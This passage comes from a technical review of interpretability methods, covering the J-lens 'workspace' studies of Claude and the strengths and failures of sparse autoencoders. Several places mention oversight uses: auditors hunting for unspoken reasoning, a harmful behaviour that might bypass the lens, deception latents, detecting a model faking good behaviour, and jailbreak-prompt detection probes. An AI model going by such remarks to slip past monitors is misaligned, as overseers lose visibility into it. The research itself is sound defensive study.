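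In the brain, a stimulus that reaches awareness triggers ignition, a sudden, all-or-nothing change in activity, whereas a weaker one fades. Dehaene and Naccache said the first draft did not demonstrate this. Gurnee and colleagues then mixed the embeddings of two countries to make ambiguous words, which they gave the model in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed near one country as the mixture changed, then jumped to the other.

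The J-lens gives coherent readouts only between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Before that range its words are mostly noise, and after it they switch to the next token. The statistics that locate the range come from the lens itself and could reflect its defects rather than a change in the model. The researchers measured the jump between countries without the lens, so the jump is separate evidence that something changes in the model at about that depth.

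Another concern was capacity, since twenty-five active vectors seem far more than the three or four items that people can hold in working memory. But several vectors can belong to one idea. At a given comma in a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared anywhere in the J-space, and one or two in any single layer. With a list of 80 related words, nearly the whole set appeared once the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. Dehaene and Naccache take this to mean that the J-space holds a small number of coherent ideas.

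At that capacity, the J-space also accounts for only a small share of the variance in activations, at most 10% beyond what random directions explain. *J-Space* notes that this doesn't mean it occupies a tenth of the dimensions or holds a tenth of the information. The model's weights give these directions unusual influence. In the middle layers, MLPs amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Some attention heads specialise in copying them between positions, and when the researchers removed the top 1% of such heads, the model reported implanted thoughts 9% of the time, down from 54%.

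The physical arrangement is quite different from the brain's. The theory predicts workspace neurons with long connections, concentrated in certain regions, whereas the J-space is a set of directions in the same stream that carries everything else. Activity in the brain also circulates in loops that can sustain a thought, while a transformer processes each token in a single pass from first layer to last, with no recurrence. Both groups note that depth might partly substitute for recurrence, and that a model can reread text it has written. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of a conversation, which probably makes any representation it has of itself very different from a person's.

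They also proposed tests that neuroscientists use on people. One requires a person to avoid an automatic response. Gurnee and colleagues adapted it by giving the model a passage that mentions croissants and the Louvre, then asking it to name either the country the passage implies or a different one. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers didn't stop the model from naming France when asked for the implied country, but made it wrongly name France about five times as often when asked for a different one. In a preliminary version of another test, the first word of a sequence determined the last. Removing the J-space harmed the model's prediction of the last word when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

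The implications for consciousness depend on assumptions that the experiments don't test. Dehaene and Naccache hold that information entering such a workspace is the same thing as the system being conscious of it, and they see clear signs of global availability and early signs of self-monitoring in Claude. Others distinguish such access from subjective experience, or think that consciousness depends on biology. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

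### Limits, replications and repairs

The most obvious limit of the J-lens is that it can identify only single-token concepts. "Blackmail" appears as the fragment "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words. The readout is also an unordered list, so if it contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", it doesn't show how they are related. At some positions the top words make no sense, and the researchers don't know whether this is noise or content they fail to recognise. They also can't explain how a concept gets into the J-space. Auditors already use the lens to look for unspoken reasoning in frontier models, but a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space.

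Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around the vocabulary limit with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word, averaged the activations at the end of those passages, and derived a direction that separates these passages from those for other words. The lens could read and swap multi-token words, such as "photosynthesis", about as well as short ones. But because it relies on correlation, it sometimes gives the answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

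Nanda and two collaborators reproduced part of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a J-lens computed from 25 prompts. The tests on multilingual prompts and misspelled words worked, and swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because the replication had errors or the model was less capable. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. Nanda suspects these questions were too easy. If the directions for "France" and "Paris" are closely related, changing one partly changes the other. He still considers the existence of some shared working memory well established, and expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model than for confirming them.

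Results on a much smaller model were worse. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, even when it was computed from 150 text sequences instead of 30. Gurnee and colleagues had already found that the J-lens predicts outputs poorly, so this ranking is not a fair test of what the J-lens is meant to do. But the J-lens also did worse than the logit lens on a task that should have favoured it. Gurnee and colleagues studied only large production models and don't know whether small ones have a comparable workspace.

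Nor could they tell whether early layers contain nothing for the lens to read or whether the lens fails there. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* offers evidence that the lens is at least partly to blame. Computing a Jacobian means working backwards through every later layer, and errors can build up along the way. The R-lens changes three rules in this backward calculation and leaves the model's forward computation as it is:

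- It treats the scale in layer normalisation as a constant.
- Many current models use the nonlinear function z·σ(z) in their MLPs. The R-lens treats σ(z) as a constant, so the slope is just σ(z).
- These MLPs also multiply two signals, a·b. Multiplying each signal by its ordinary derivative and adding the results gives a·b + b·a, twice the actual product, so the R-lens gives each signal half.

The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested, but on the others it found more of the intermediate steps than the J-lens, and its lead grew with model size. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared on the word "sushi" at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens. On "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. On nearly all the models, removing R-lens directions for the middle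 step of 30 questions also reduced accuracy more than removing J-lens directions, so the early readable words reflect something the models use to answer. This doesn't settle where the workspace in Claude begins, because these were open models and a link from "sushi" to "Japan" could be simple recall that happens before any workspace forms.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) describe a further repair, the J++ lens. They found that some positions contribute very noisy Jacobians to the average. Their method sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines these with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. It also adopts the R-lens rules and filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, the J++ lens found intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. It still uses one matrix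 per layer, so it applies the same linear correction to every input.

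## Sparse autoencoders, from a one-layer model to frontier models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large set of directions from a model's activations, without the labelled examples that a probe needs or the fixed vocabulary that a lens uses. Researchers work out afterwards what each direction stands for. If the superposition hypothesis is right, an SAE might recover the list of the model's features.

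### Encoder, decoder and penalty

The encoder turns an activation h into a list of m strengths, and the decoder uses them to rebuild h:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + … + f_m·d_m + b_d

Each of the m units is called a latent and has a strength f_i and a direction d_i, which is a vector of length 1. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary, and it usually has many more directions than h has entries. Many papers call the latents features, but a latent is something the SAE has learned and may not match a feature of the model.

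Training minimises the average, over many activations, of

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + … + f_m)

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The penalty, whose weight λ the researcher chooses, rewards leaving most latents at zero.

The model in the earlier example writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). With "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 1, the activation is (2.6, 0.8). An encoder with the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) recovers the strengths 2 and 1, and the decoder rebuilds (2.6, 0.8) from them. If the dictionary also had a latent along (0, 1), the decoder could rebuild the same activation as 2.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1). Those strengths sum to 3.4 instead of 3, so the penalty favours using "cat" and "happy".

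As before, the vector that reads "cat" differs from the direction that writes it. Their cosine similarity is 0.8, where 1 would mean that they point the same way. In a replication that accompanies Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), Neel Nanda found a median similarity of only 0.5.

To train an SAE, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, save its activations at one place in the network and shuffle them. They then adjust the SAE's weights using these activations, while keeping the language model's weights fixed. During training, some latents stop responding to anything. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these dead latents to match activations that the SAE rebuilt badly.

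Bricken and colleagues chose not to use stronger search algorithms, partly because these might recover features that the model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is only about as powerful as the first half of an MLP layer.

### How the penalty shrinks strengths

The penalty also distorts the strengths it is supposed to select. Suppose a latent's true strength is 2, λ is 0.4, and the rest of the reconstruction is already right. The loss then depends on the latent's strength f as

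(f − 2)² + 0.4f

The loss, (f − 2)² + 0.4f, has slope 2(f − 2) + 0.4, which is zero at f = 1.8. Compared with f = 2, the squared error rises from 0 to 0.04, but the penalty falls from 0.80 to 0.72. For any true strength above 0.2, the optimum is 0.2 too low, so a strength of 2 loses 10% and a strength of 0.5 loses 40%. Anything below 0.2 becomes zero.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, judged that this shrinkage significantly harms SAEs regardless of their size. They tried a different penalty, which improved their numerical measures but made the latents harder to interpret, and they could not identify why.

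Shrinkage happens because one penalty controls both which latents are on and how strong they are. Newer designs separate the two. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths for each activation, sets the rest to zero, and needs no penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it for language models in 2024. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold, leaves strengths above it unchanged, and sets those below it to zero.

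Suppose the encoder computes 2.0, 0.9 and 0.3 for three latents, and the last is noise. TopK with k = 2 gives 2.0, 0.9 and 0, and so does JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5. An ordinary ReLU could remove the noise only by subtracting something from every strength, and subtracting 0.5 gives 1.5, 0.4 and 0. If the next activation gives 2.0, 0.3 and 0.1, TopK keeps the 0.3 because it always keeps the two largest values, while JumpReLU drops it.

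JumpReLU SAEs still need a penalty, but it counts the active latents instead of adding up their strengths. In the example with a true strength of 2, lowering f to 1.8 would no longer reduce the penalty, so the optimum is exactly 2. However, a count doesn't change when a threshold moves slightly, so it has no slope that training can use. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses an approximate slope instead. It also penalises the squared difference between the count and a target, which keeps the average number of active latents near that target.

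No design is best on every measure. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, discusses BatchTopK, which shares one quota of active features across a batch of activations. BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but its results against JumpReLU are mixed on how much the reconstruction harms the language model's predictions. The size of the quota, k, can also matter a great deal. In one synthetic experiment with 128 known features, TopK recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 and 23.4% with k = 50.

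### Matryoshka SAEs

Rewarding sparsity can also leave gaps in what a latent responds to. Suppose a model represents every animal along one direction and, for cats, adds a perpendicular "cat" direction, each with strength 1. With one latent per direction, a text about cats activates two latents, and their strengths sum to 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the directions would need a strength of only 1.41. Training therefore favours a "cat" latent that has "animal" built into its direction, together with an "animal" latent that responds to dogs and horses but not to cats.

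Researchers call this absorption. Anyone who used the "animal" latent to detect animals would miss every cat, and Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that an inactive latent doesn't mean the information is absent. Penalizing the number of active latents instead of their total strength doesn't help, because activating one latent still incurs a smaller penalty than activating two.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address this problem by training dictionaries of several sizes at once, each contained in the next. For example, the first 1,000 latents, the first 10,000 and the full set each have to reconstruct the activation on their own, and the loss adds up all three errors. The smallest dictionary has too few latents to give every kind of animal its own, so its "animal" latent has to respond to cats as well. The larger dictionaries include that latent at the same strength, so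 their later latents only have to add what is specific to cats. The full reconstruction is somewhat less accurate, because training no longer minimises its error alone. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the method makes absorption less common but does not eliminate it.

### Labelling the latents

Training gives each latent a direction but no name. To name a latent, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most and look for what they have in common. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also describes labelling a latent by its output, which amounts to applying the logit lens to the latent's direction. The survey cites evidence that output-based labels are more useful for controlling a model's behaviour.

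Looking only at the passages that activate a neuron most strongly can make it appear more interpretable than it is, since many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning there and others at lower strengths. Bricken and colleagues therefore divided each latent's range of activation strengths into 11 intervals and sampled passages from all of them. One of the researchers rated how well a single explanation fitted each of 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons, without knowing which were which. The team regarded scores above 8 as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning that he could not form any hypothesis about the typical neuron.

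Nobody can rate millions of latents this way, so researchers have language models write and test the labels. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude examples of a latent's activations and asked for an explanation. Claude then predicted, from the explanation alone, how active the latent would be on each token of 60 other passages. The predictions matched the real activations much better for latents than for neurons. Claude also judged from the explanation which tokens a latent or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

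*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open-source version of this process with five ways to score labels that take less compute. One scores how interpretable the effects of changing a latent are, and it accounts for some latents that the other scores miss. McDougall and colleagues use a classification test in which a model reads the label and a shuffled set of passages, and has to pick out the ones that activate the latent.

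The strength of such a test depends on the choice of passages that don't activate the latent. If those passages are chosen at random, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" could score well for a latent that responds to any suspension bridge. Lamsiyah and colleagues regard tests with closely related counterexamples as stronger evidence, and labels based only on selected activating passages as weak evidence.

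### One layer, then six

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its MLP activations, and examined one with 4,096 latents most closely.

One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Among tokens where its activation exceeded 5, 98% were Arabic. The latent did not respond to some Arabic tokens, such as the prefix "al-", but another latent did. No single neuron was equivalent to this latent, and the neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of languages.

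The researchers also tested how the latent affects the model's output. Setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding it at its highest observed value made the model produce Arabic script after a list of numbers. SAE training uses no information about a latent's effect on the output, so the match between what activates this latent and what it causes is good evidence that the model uses the direction.

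Towards Monosemanticity reports two checks on whether the latents reflect only the text. First, the researchers trained a second model from a different random start and found an Arabic-script latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of its counterpart in the first model. When each latent was paired with its best match, the median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Second, they trained an SAE on a copy of the model with its weights shuffled. Many of the resulting latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers could not interpret others.

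Replacing the MLP's activations with reconstructions from the 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the loss that the MLP accounts for. The figure rose to 94.5% with 131,072 latents and a weaker sparsity penalty. Bricken and colleagues warned against reading too much into these percentages, partly because each further gain may require more latents than the last.

A one-layer model is also an easy case for causal tests, because a latent affects the output scores almost directly, with no later layers in between. But Cunningham and others studied a six-layer model and found that latents from the residual stream and from an MLP layer were substantially more interpretable than neurons. Their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), describes a latent that responds only to apostrophes, though not to all of them. Two others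 respond to apostrophes in different contexts, such as "I'll" and "don't".

### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Researchers did not yet know whether the method would work on commercial models. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported results for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The following month, the OpenAI team that introduced TopK published an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4.

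The best-known latent from Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. On average, it was the most active latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. It responded more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges.

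To test the latent's effect, the researchers held it at a fixed strength, which they call clamping. This amounts to adding

(new strength − old strength) × d_i

to the residual stream, which leaves the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild unchanged. With the latent at ten times its highest normal strength, the model identified itself as the bridge.

Another latent responds to errors in code. It was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero. When the researchers clamped it to a high value, the model reported an error in correct code. When they clamped it to a large negative value on code with a real error, the model gave the output that the corrected code would have produced.

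Such strengths lie far outside the normal range, so clamping mainly shows what effects a direction can have. Removing a latent that is already active gives better evidence about the model's usual computation. For the prompt "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", Templeton and colleagues removed each active latent in turn and measured how much this lowered the model's score for "sad" relative to "happy". The latents for wanting to be alone and for sadness had the largest effects. Latents for the word "alone" and for "be" in "want to be" were among the most active but had less effect on the prediction.

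The researchers chose the latents for their detailed studies because these were easy to interpret, so they also compared 100 random latents from the smallest SAE with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote and tested the labels, and the latents were again much more interpretable on average. The researchers also found latents for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but stressed that a model can represent lies without telling any. A deception latent could also be active when a model reads about deception.

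### Concepts without a latent

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. They suspected that the missing concepts were the rare ones, and tested this on 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods.

Whether a concept had its own latent depended strongly on how often its name appeared in the training text. A concept was more likely than not to have one if its frequency was above a threshold slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of latents that were not dead. An SAE would therefore need about a billion working latents to be likely to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The proportion of dead latents rose from about 2% in the smallest SAE to 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million of its 34 million latents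 in use.

A reconstruction may contain a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City. But rare concepts represented by such combinations are harder to find by searching through the latents' labels.

### What a dictionary costs

An SAE has a direction and an encoder row for every latent, so its weight count is about twice the activation width times the number of latents. At GPT-3's width of 12,288, an SAE with 34 million latents would have about 825 billion weights, nearly five times as many as GPT-3, and would cover only one layer.

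The computation needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents times the number of activations. Templeton and colleagues suggest that an SAE might need a fixed number of examples of each feature to learn it. If so, the number of activations has to grow in proportion to the number of latents, and the computation grows with the square of the dictionary's size. Going from 12 million working latents to a billion would then take about 7,000 times as much computation. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding every feature in every layer with existing methods would be unworkable because it would take much more computation than training the language model had.

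Activations also take a lot of space to store. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations of 512 numbers each, which would fill about 8 terabytes at two bytes per number. The same number of activations from one layer of a model as wide as GPT-3 would fill about 200 terabytes.

Checking the labels thoroughly would also be expensive. The strictest test would be to replace every latent's activation with a prediction based on its label, then measure how well the language model still works. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that doing this for 100,000 latents on a single 4,096-token text would cost between $12,500 and $25,000.

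### Open dictionaries

Few research groups can pay for this, so most depend on dictionaries that others publish. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection for its open Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. It contains SAEs for every layer of all five model sizes, along with transcoders, which imitate MLP layers. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total. Google DeepMind says that, to its knowledge, this is the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab so far (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025).

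McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer, in sizes of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents. For four layers of each model, they also trained residual stream SAEs with about a million latents. Templeton and colleagues used far more latents for their single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, but having SAEs in every layer lets researchers follow a concept from layer to layer. For the chat versions of the models, McDougall and colleagues adapted the SAEs to activations from the models' own replies to users.

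In automated tests on the 1-billion-parameter model, latents that were active less often tended to be easier to interpret. Larger dictionaries and more latents active at a time improved the reconstruction but had little effect on how interpretable the latents were. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends a medium setting of about 262,000 latents, with 30 to 60 active at a time, to most people who want to study a behaviour.

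Some designs cover several layers at once, so that a feature spread over many layers can have a single latent. The parameter count of these designs grows with the square of the number of layers, and McDougall and colleagues trained the most demanding type only for the two smallest models.

They also say they are now less interested in new SAE designs than in using existing ones to find the causes of strange model behaviour, and that they want to see SAEs compared with simpler methods on practical tasks.

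## Controlled tests of sparse autoencoders

Readable labels and demonstrations such as the Golden Gate Bridge latent don't show how much of a model's computation an SAE captures, or whether a simpler method would do as well. Since 2024, researchers have run controlled tests of both questions, mostly on open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The results disappointed many people who had worked on SAEs, though some of the tests had problems too.

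### What a reconstruction loses

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with reconstructions from their SAE, which had 16 million latents. The reconstructions recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

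Both figures describe the same rise in loss. The share recovered makes the SAE look better than it is, because the comparison is with a model whose activations have been zeroed. Loss also falls very slowly as training computation grows, so a small rise can cancel the benefit of a great deal of training. As a hypothetical example, suppose the original loss is 2.0, zeroing the activations raises it to 13, and a model trained with a tenth of the computation reaches 2.24. An SAE that raises the loss to 2.24 recovers 10.76/11, or 98%, yet leaves the model no better than the one trained with a tenth of the computation. Converting a rise in loss to lost training computation requires a curve of loss against computation, which is hard to obtain for most models. The GPT-4 figure also covers only one SAE at one layer, and tracing a computation through a model may require one at every layer.

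Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but apparently not to zero. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 results includes a term that doesn't depend on the number of latents. It works out at about 20% of the variance with 32 latents active at a time and 18% with 128. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found something similar in published SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. With W latents, their fit for the unexplained share of the variance is

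0.186 + 2.708 · W^(−0.317)

which gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for about a million, and never falls below 18.6%. These floors are extrapolations, but the two teams reached them with different models and SAE designs.

Engels and colleagues then examined what the error consists of. Depending on the SAE, a linear map from the original activation could predict between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. In the Gemma 2 9B layer, adding this prediction to the reconstruction left about 12% of the activation's variance unexplained, roughly regardless of dictionary size. They also trained new SAEs on the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it less well and had less interpretable latents. A stronger search for the best combination of latents barely reduced the unpredictable part. That part probably contains few features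 that a larger dictionary would pick up, but it contributes to the rise in loss roughly in proportion to its size.

Whether a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction errors are unusually harmful depends on what they are compared with. Engels and colleagues report that Gurnee (2024) found the errors raise the language model's loss more than random changes of the same size. Later experiments instead compared the errors with changes along the difference between two real activations, and the gap in loss disappeared.

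Researchers can also work around the error by including it in a circuit as a separate node, as Adrià Garriga-Alonso describes in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. The latents and the error add up to the original activation, so the model behaves normally. If the error node matters for a behaviour, the researcher knows that the SAE has missed something, but not what it missed.

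### Split and absorbed latents

Testing whether latents match a model's own features requires a property whose correct value is known. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and used published SAEs to examine its activations at the word (here, "dog").

One SAE had a latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Researchers call this splitting, and it becomes more common as dictionaries grow. It does little harm, because anyone who finds both latents can use them together.

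Absorption, described earlier with the example of cats and animals, is harder to notice. In another SAE, a latent that seemed to stand for "starts with S" was inactive on the word "short", while a latent for "short" was active. The second latent's direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with a probe for the letter S as the main latent's, but the latent was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Removing its contribution made the model much worse at naming the first letter. Removing only the part outside the probe's direction had no significant effect, so the latent for "short" was supplying the information about the first letter.

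Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. No SAE's latents identified first letters as well as ordinary probes did. Absorption also appeared in a toy example with four perpendicular features when one feature occurred only together with another. An SAE can therefore get the features wrong even when the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly. A latent for deception could miss the kinds of deception that have latents of their own.

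### One model, many dictionaries

If SAEs found a model's own units, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same units. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts shared only about 30% of their features. Peng and colleagues' higher figure of 70% came from comparing small dictionaries with larger ones on embedding models, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

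Leask and colleagues (2025) concluded that SAEs do not find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is complete and cannot be broken down further. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann, Leask and colleagues, 2024) compared SAEs on GPT-2 and Pythia-410M and found that larger ones contain some latents similar to those in smaller ones and others that are entirely new, so the smaller SAEs are incomplete. The latents in a large SAE may also be divisible. Chanin and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a second SAE on the directions learned by the first. The second SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

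The scale of the input affects which features an SAE recovers. SAEs minimise squared error, so if one direction in the activations is stretched by a factor of 100, errors along it count 10,000 times as much. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, generated synthetic data from known features, stretched it, and trained SAEs with and without undoing the stretch. Undoing it raised the average match with the true features from 0.51 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. When they generated the features in the stretched space instead, undoing the stretch made the match worse. Both versions of the data contained the same information, and in a language model nobody knows which scale is right.

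Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind accept much of this. In a March 2025 report on negative results with SAEs, they write that current SAEs are far from capturing a model's true concepts, and that such concepts may not exist. But they argue that an approximate description could still be good enough to be useful in practice, for debugging a strange failure or detecting a model that is faking good behaviour.

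### Random models and random directions

Another control is to train SAEs on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, as Heap and colleagues (2025) did. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that in several of their settings, automated tests rated the latents about as interpretable as those from trained models. A random network still preserves information about its input tokens, and text itself has plenty of structure, so some interpretable latents are to be expected. The result shows that a high average interpretability score is not evidence of learned computation. Garriga-Alonso reads it mainly as a sign that automated labelling is still poor, and points out that the same study found better results for trained models in small networks with known concepts.

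Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues began *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (first posted February 2026) with synthetic data. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, summed about 20 of them to make each example, and trained four SAE designs, each with exactly 3,200 latents. When every feature was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK matched only three of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones.

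This is a severe test because the data have a width of 100, which is about the minimum at which even an ideal search could tell which 20 of 3,200 features are active. That minimum comes from the compressed-sensing estimate k log(m/k), which holds only up to a constant factor. Still, TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, so an SAE can find the directions, and the variance explained did not show that the other designs had missed them.

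The researchers then trained SAEs with about 74,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. In one, the decoder's directions were frozen at their random starting values, and in another, the encoder's weights were. In the third, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

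| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of automated labels (BatchTopK) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detecting a concept with one latent (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

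The soft-frozen version comes close to full training on every measure for which the table gives its score, but its directions are far from random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to its starting point. Two random directions in a space of over 2,000 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this constraint leaves a lot of room to learn. The versions with truly frozen parts did clearly worse at reconstruction and at editing facts. They kept up only at detecting concepts with a single latent, probably because some of 74,000 latents will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves, and the results don't support a stronger conclusion.

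### SAEs against ordinary probes

If latents correspond to useful concepts, a classifier trained on a few of them should perform well compared with one trained on the raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 data sets, focusing on conditions that might favour SAEs: few labelled examples, incorrect labels, and test data that differ from the training data. Averaged over the data sets, classifiers trained on SAE latents did worse than plain logistic regression on the activations in every condition.

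SAE probes did best on some individual data sets, so they might be useful as one option among several. But Kantamneni and colleagues could not find a combination of methods that consistently did better with SAE probes than without them. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, they describe being repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once they found a stronger baseline. They also suspect that better reconstruction, the target of most work on new SAE designs, may be a poor predictor of how well an SAE does on practical tasks.

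When the relevant information is spread over a whole prompt, a researcher can take each SAE latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt and train a classifier on those values. Anthropic researchers found that this method had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. Most of the comparisons that favoured SAEs had used ordinary probes that read a single token as the baseline, and the advantage shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues used probes that learn which tokens to attend to.

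Google DeepMind's test used a single task with obvious uses, detecting prompts with harmful intent. Smith and colleagues trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using about 4,000 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, additions meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The harmless prompts included tasks that only quote a harmful request, such as counting its words. To test the probes on unfamiliar data, the team used prompts from other sources, new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating a harmful request in capital letters.

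The ordinary linear probe reached an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 is perfect. No single latent could separate even the training prompts. Probes that used about 20 latents could, and they also handled new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. The team had expected them to do better there, because a probe on a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than one on thousands of raw numbers. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap. Even a linear probe on the full reconstruction scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one on the original activation, so the SAEs had lost some of the relevant information.

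Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAE may lack latents for some of the concepts involved, or have distorted ones. It may also have good latents for accidental patterns, in which case sparsity would not necessarily keep a probe from relying on them. They are unsure whether even an ideal SAE should have won. The ordinary probe was also nearly perfect, which left the SAE little room to do better. The broader comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence against SAE probes. Together with other negative results, it helped persuade the DeepMind team to give basic SAE research a lower priority.

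### Steering compared

Clamping a latent produces striking demonstrations, but methods that take less compute often control a model better. Chanin reports that SAE steering did worse than both prompting and difference-of-means directions on AxBench, a set of tests published by Wu and colleagues in 2025. On CLaS-Bench, which tests whether steering can make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, difference-of-means directions scored 84.5 when computed from the residual stream and 42.3 when computed from SAE latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

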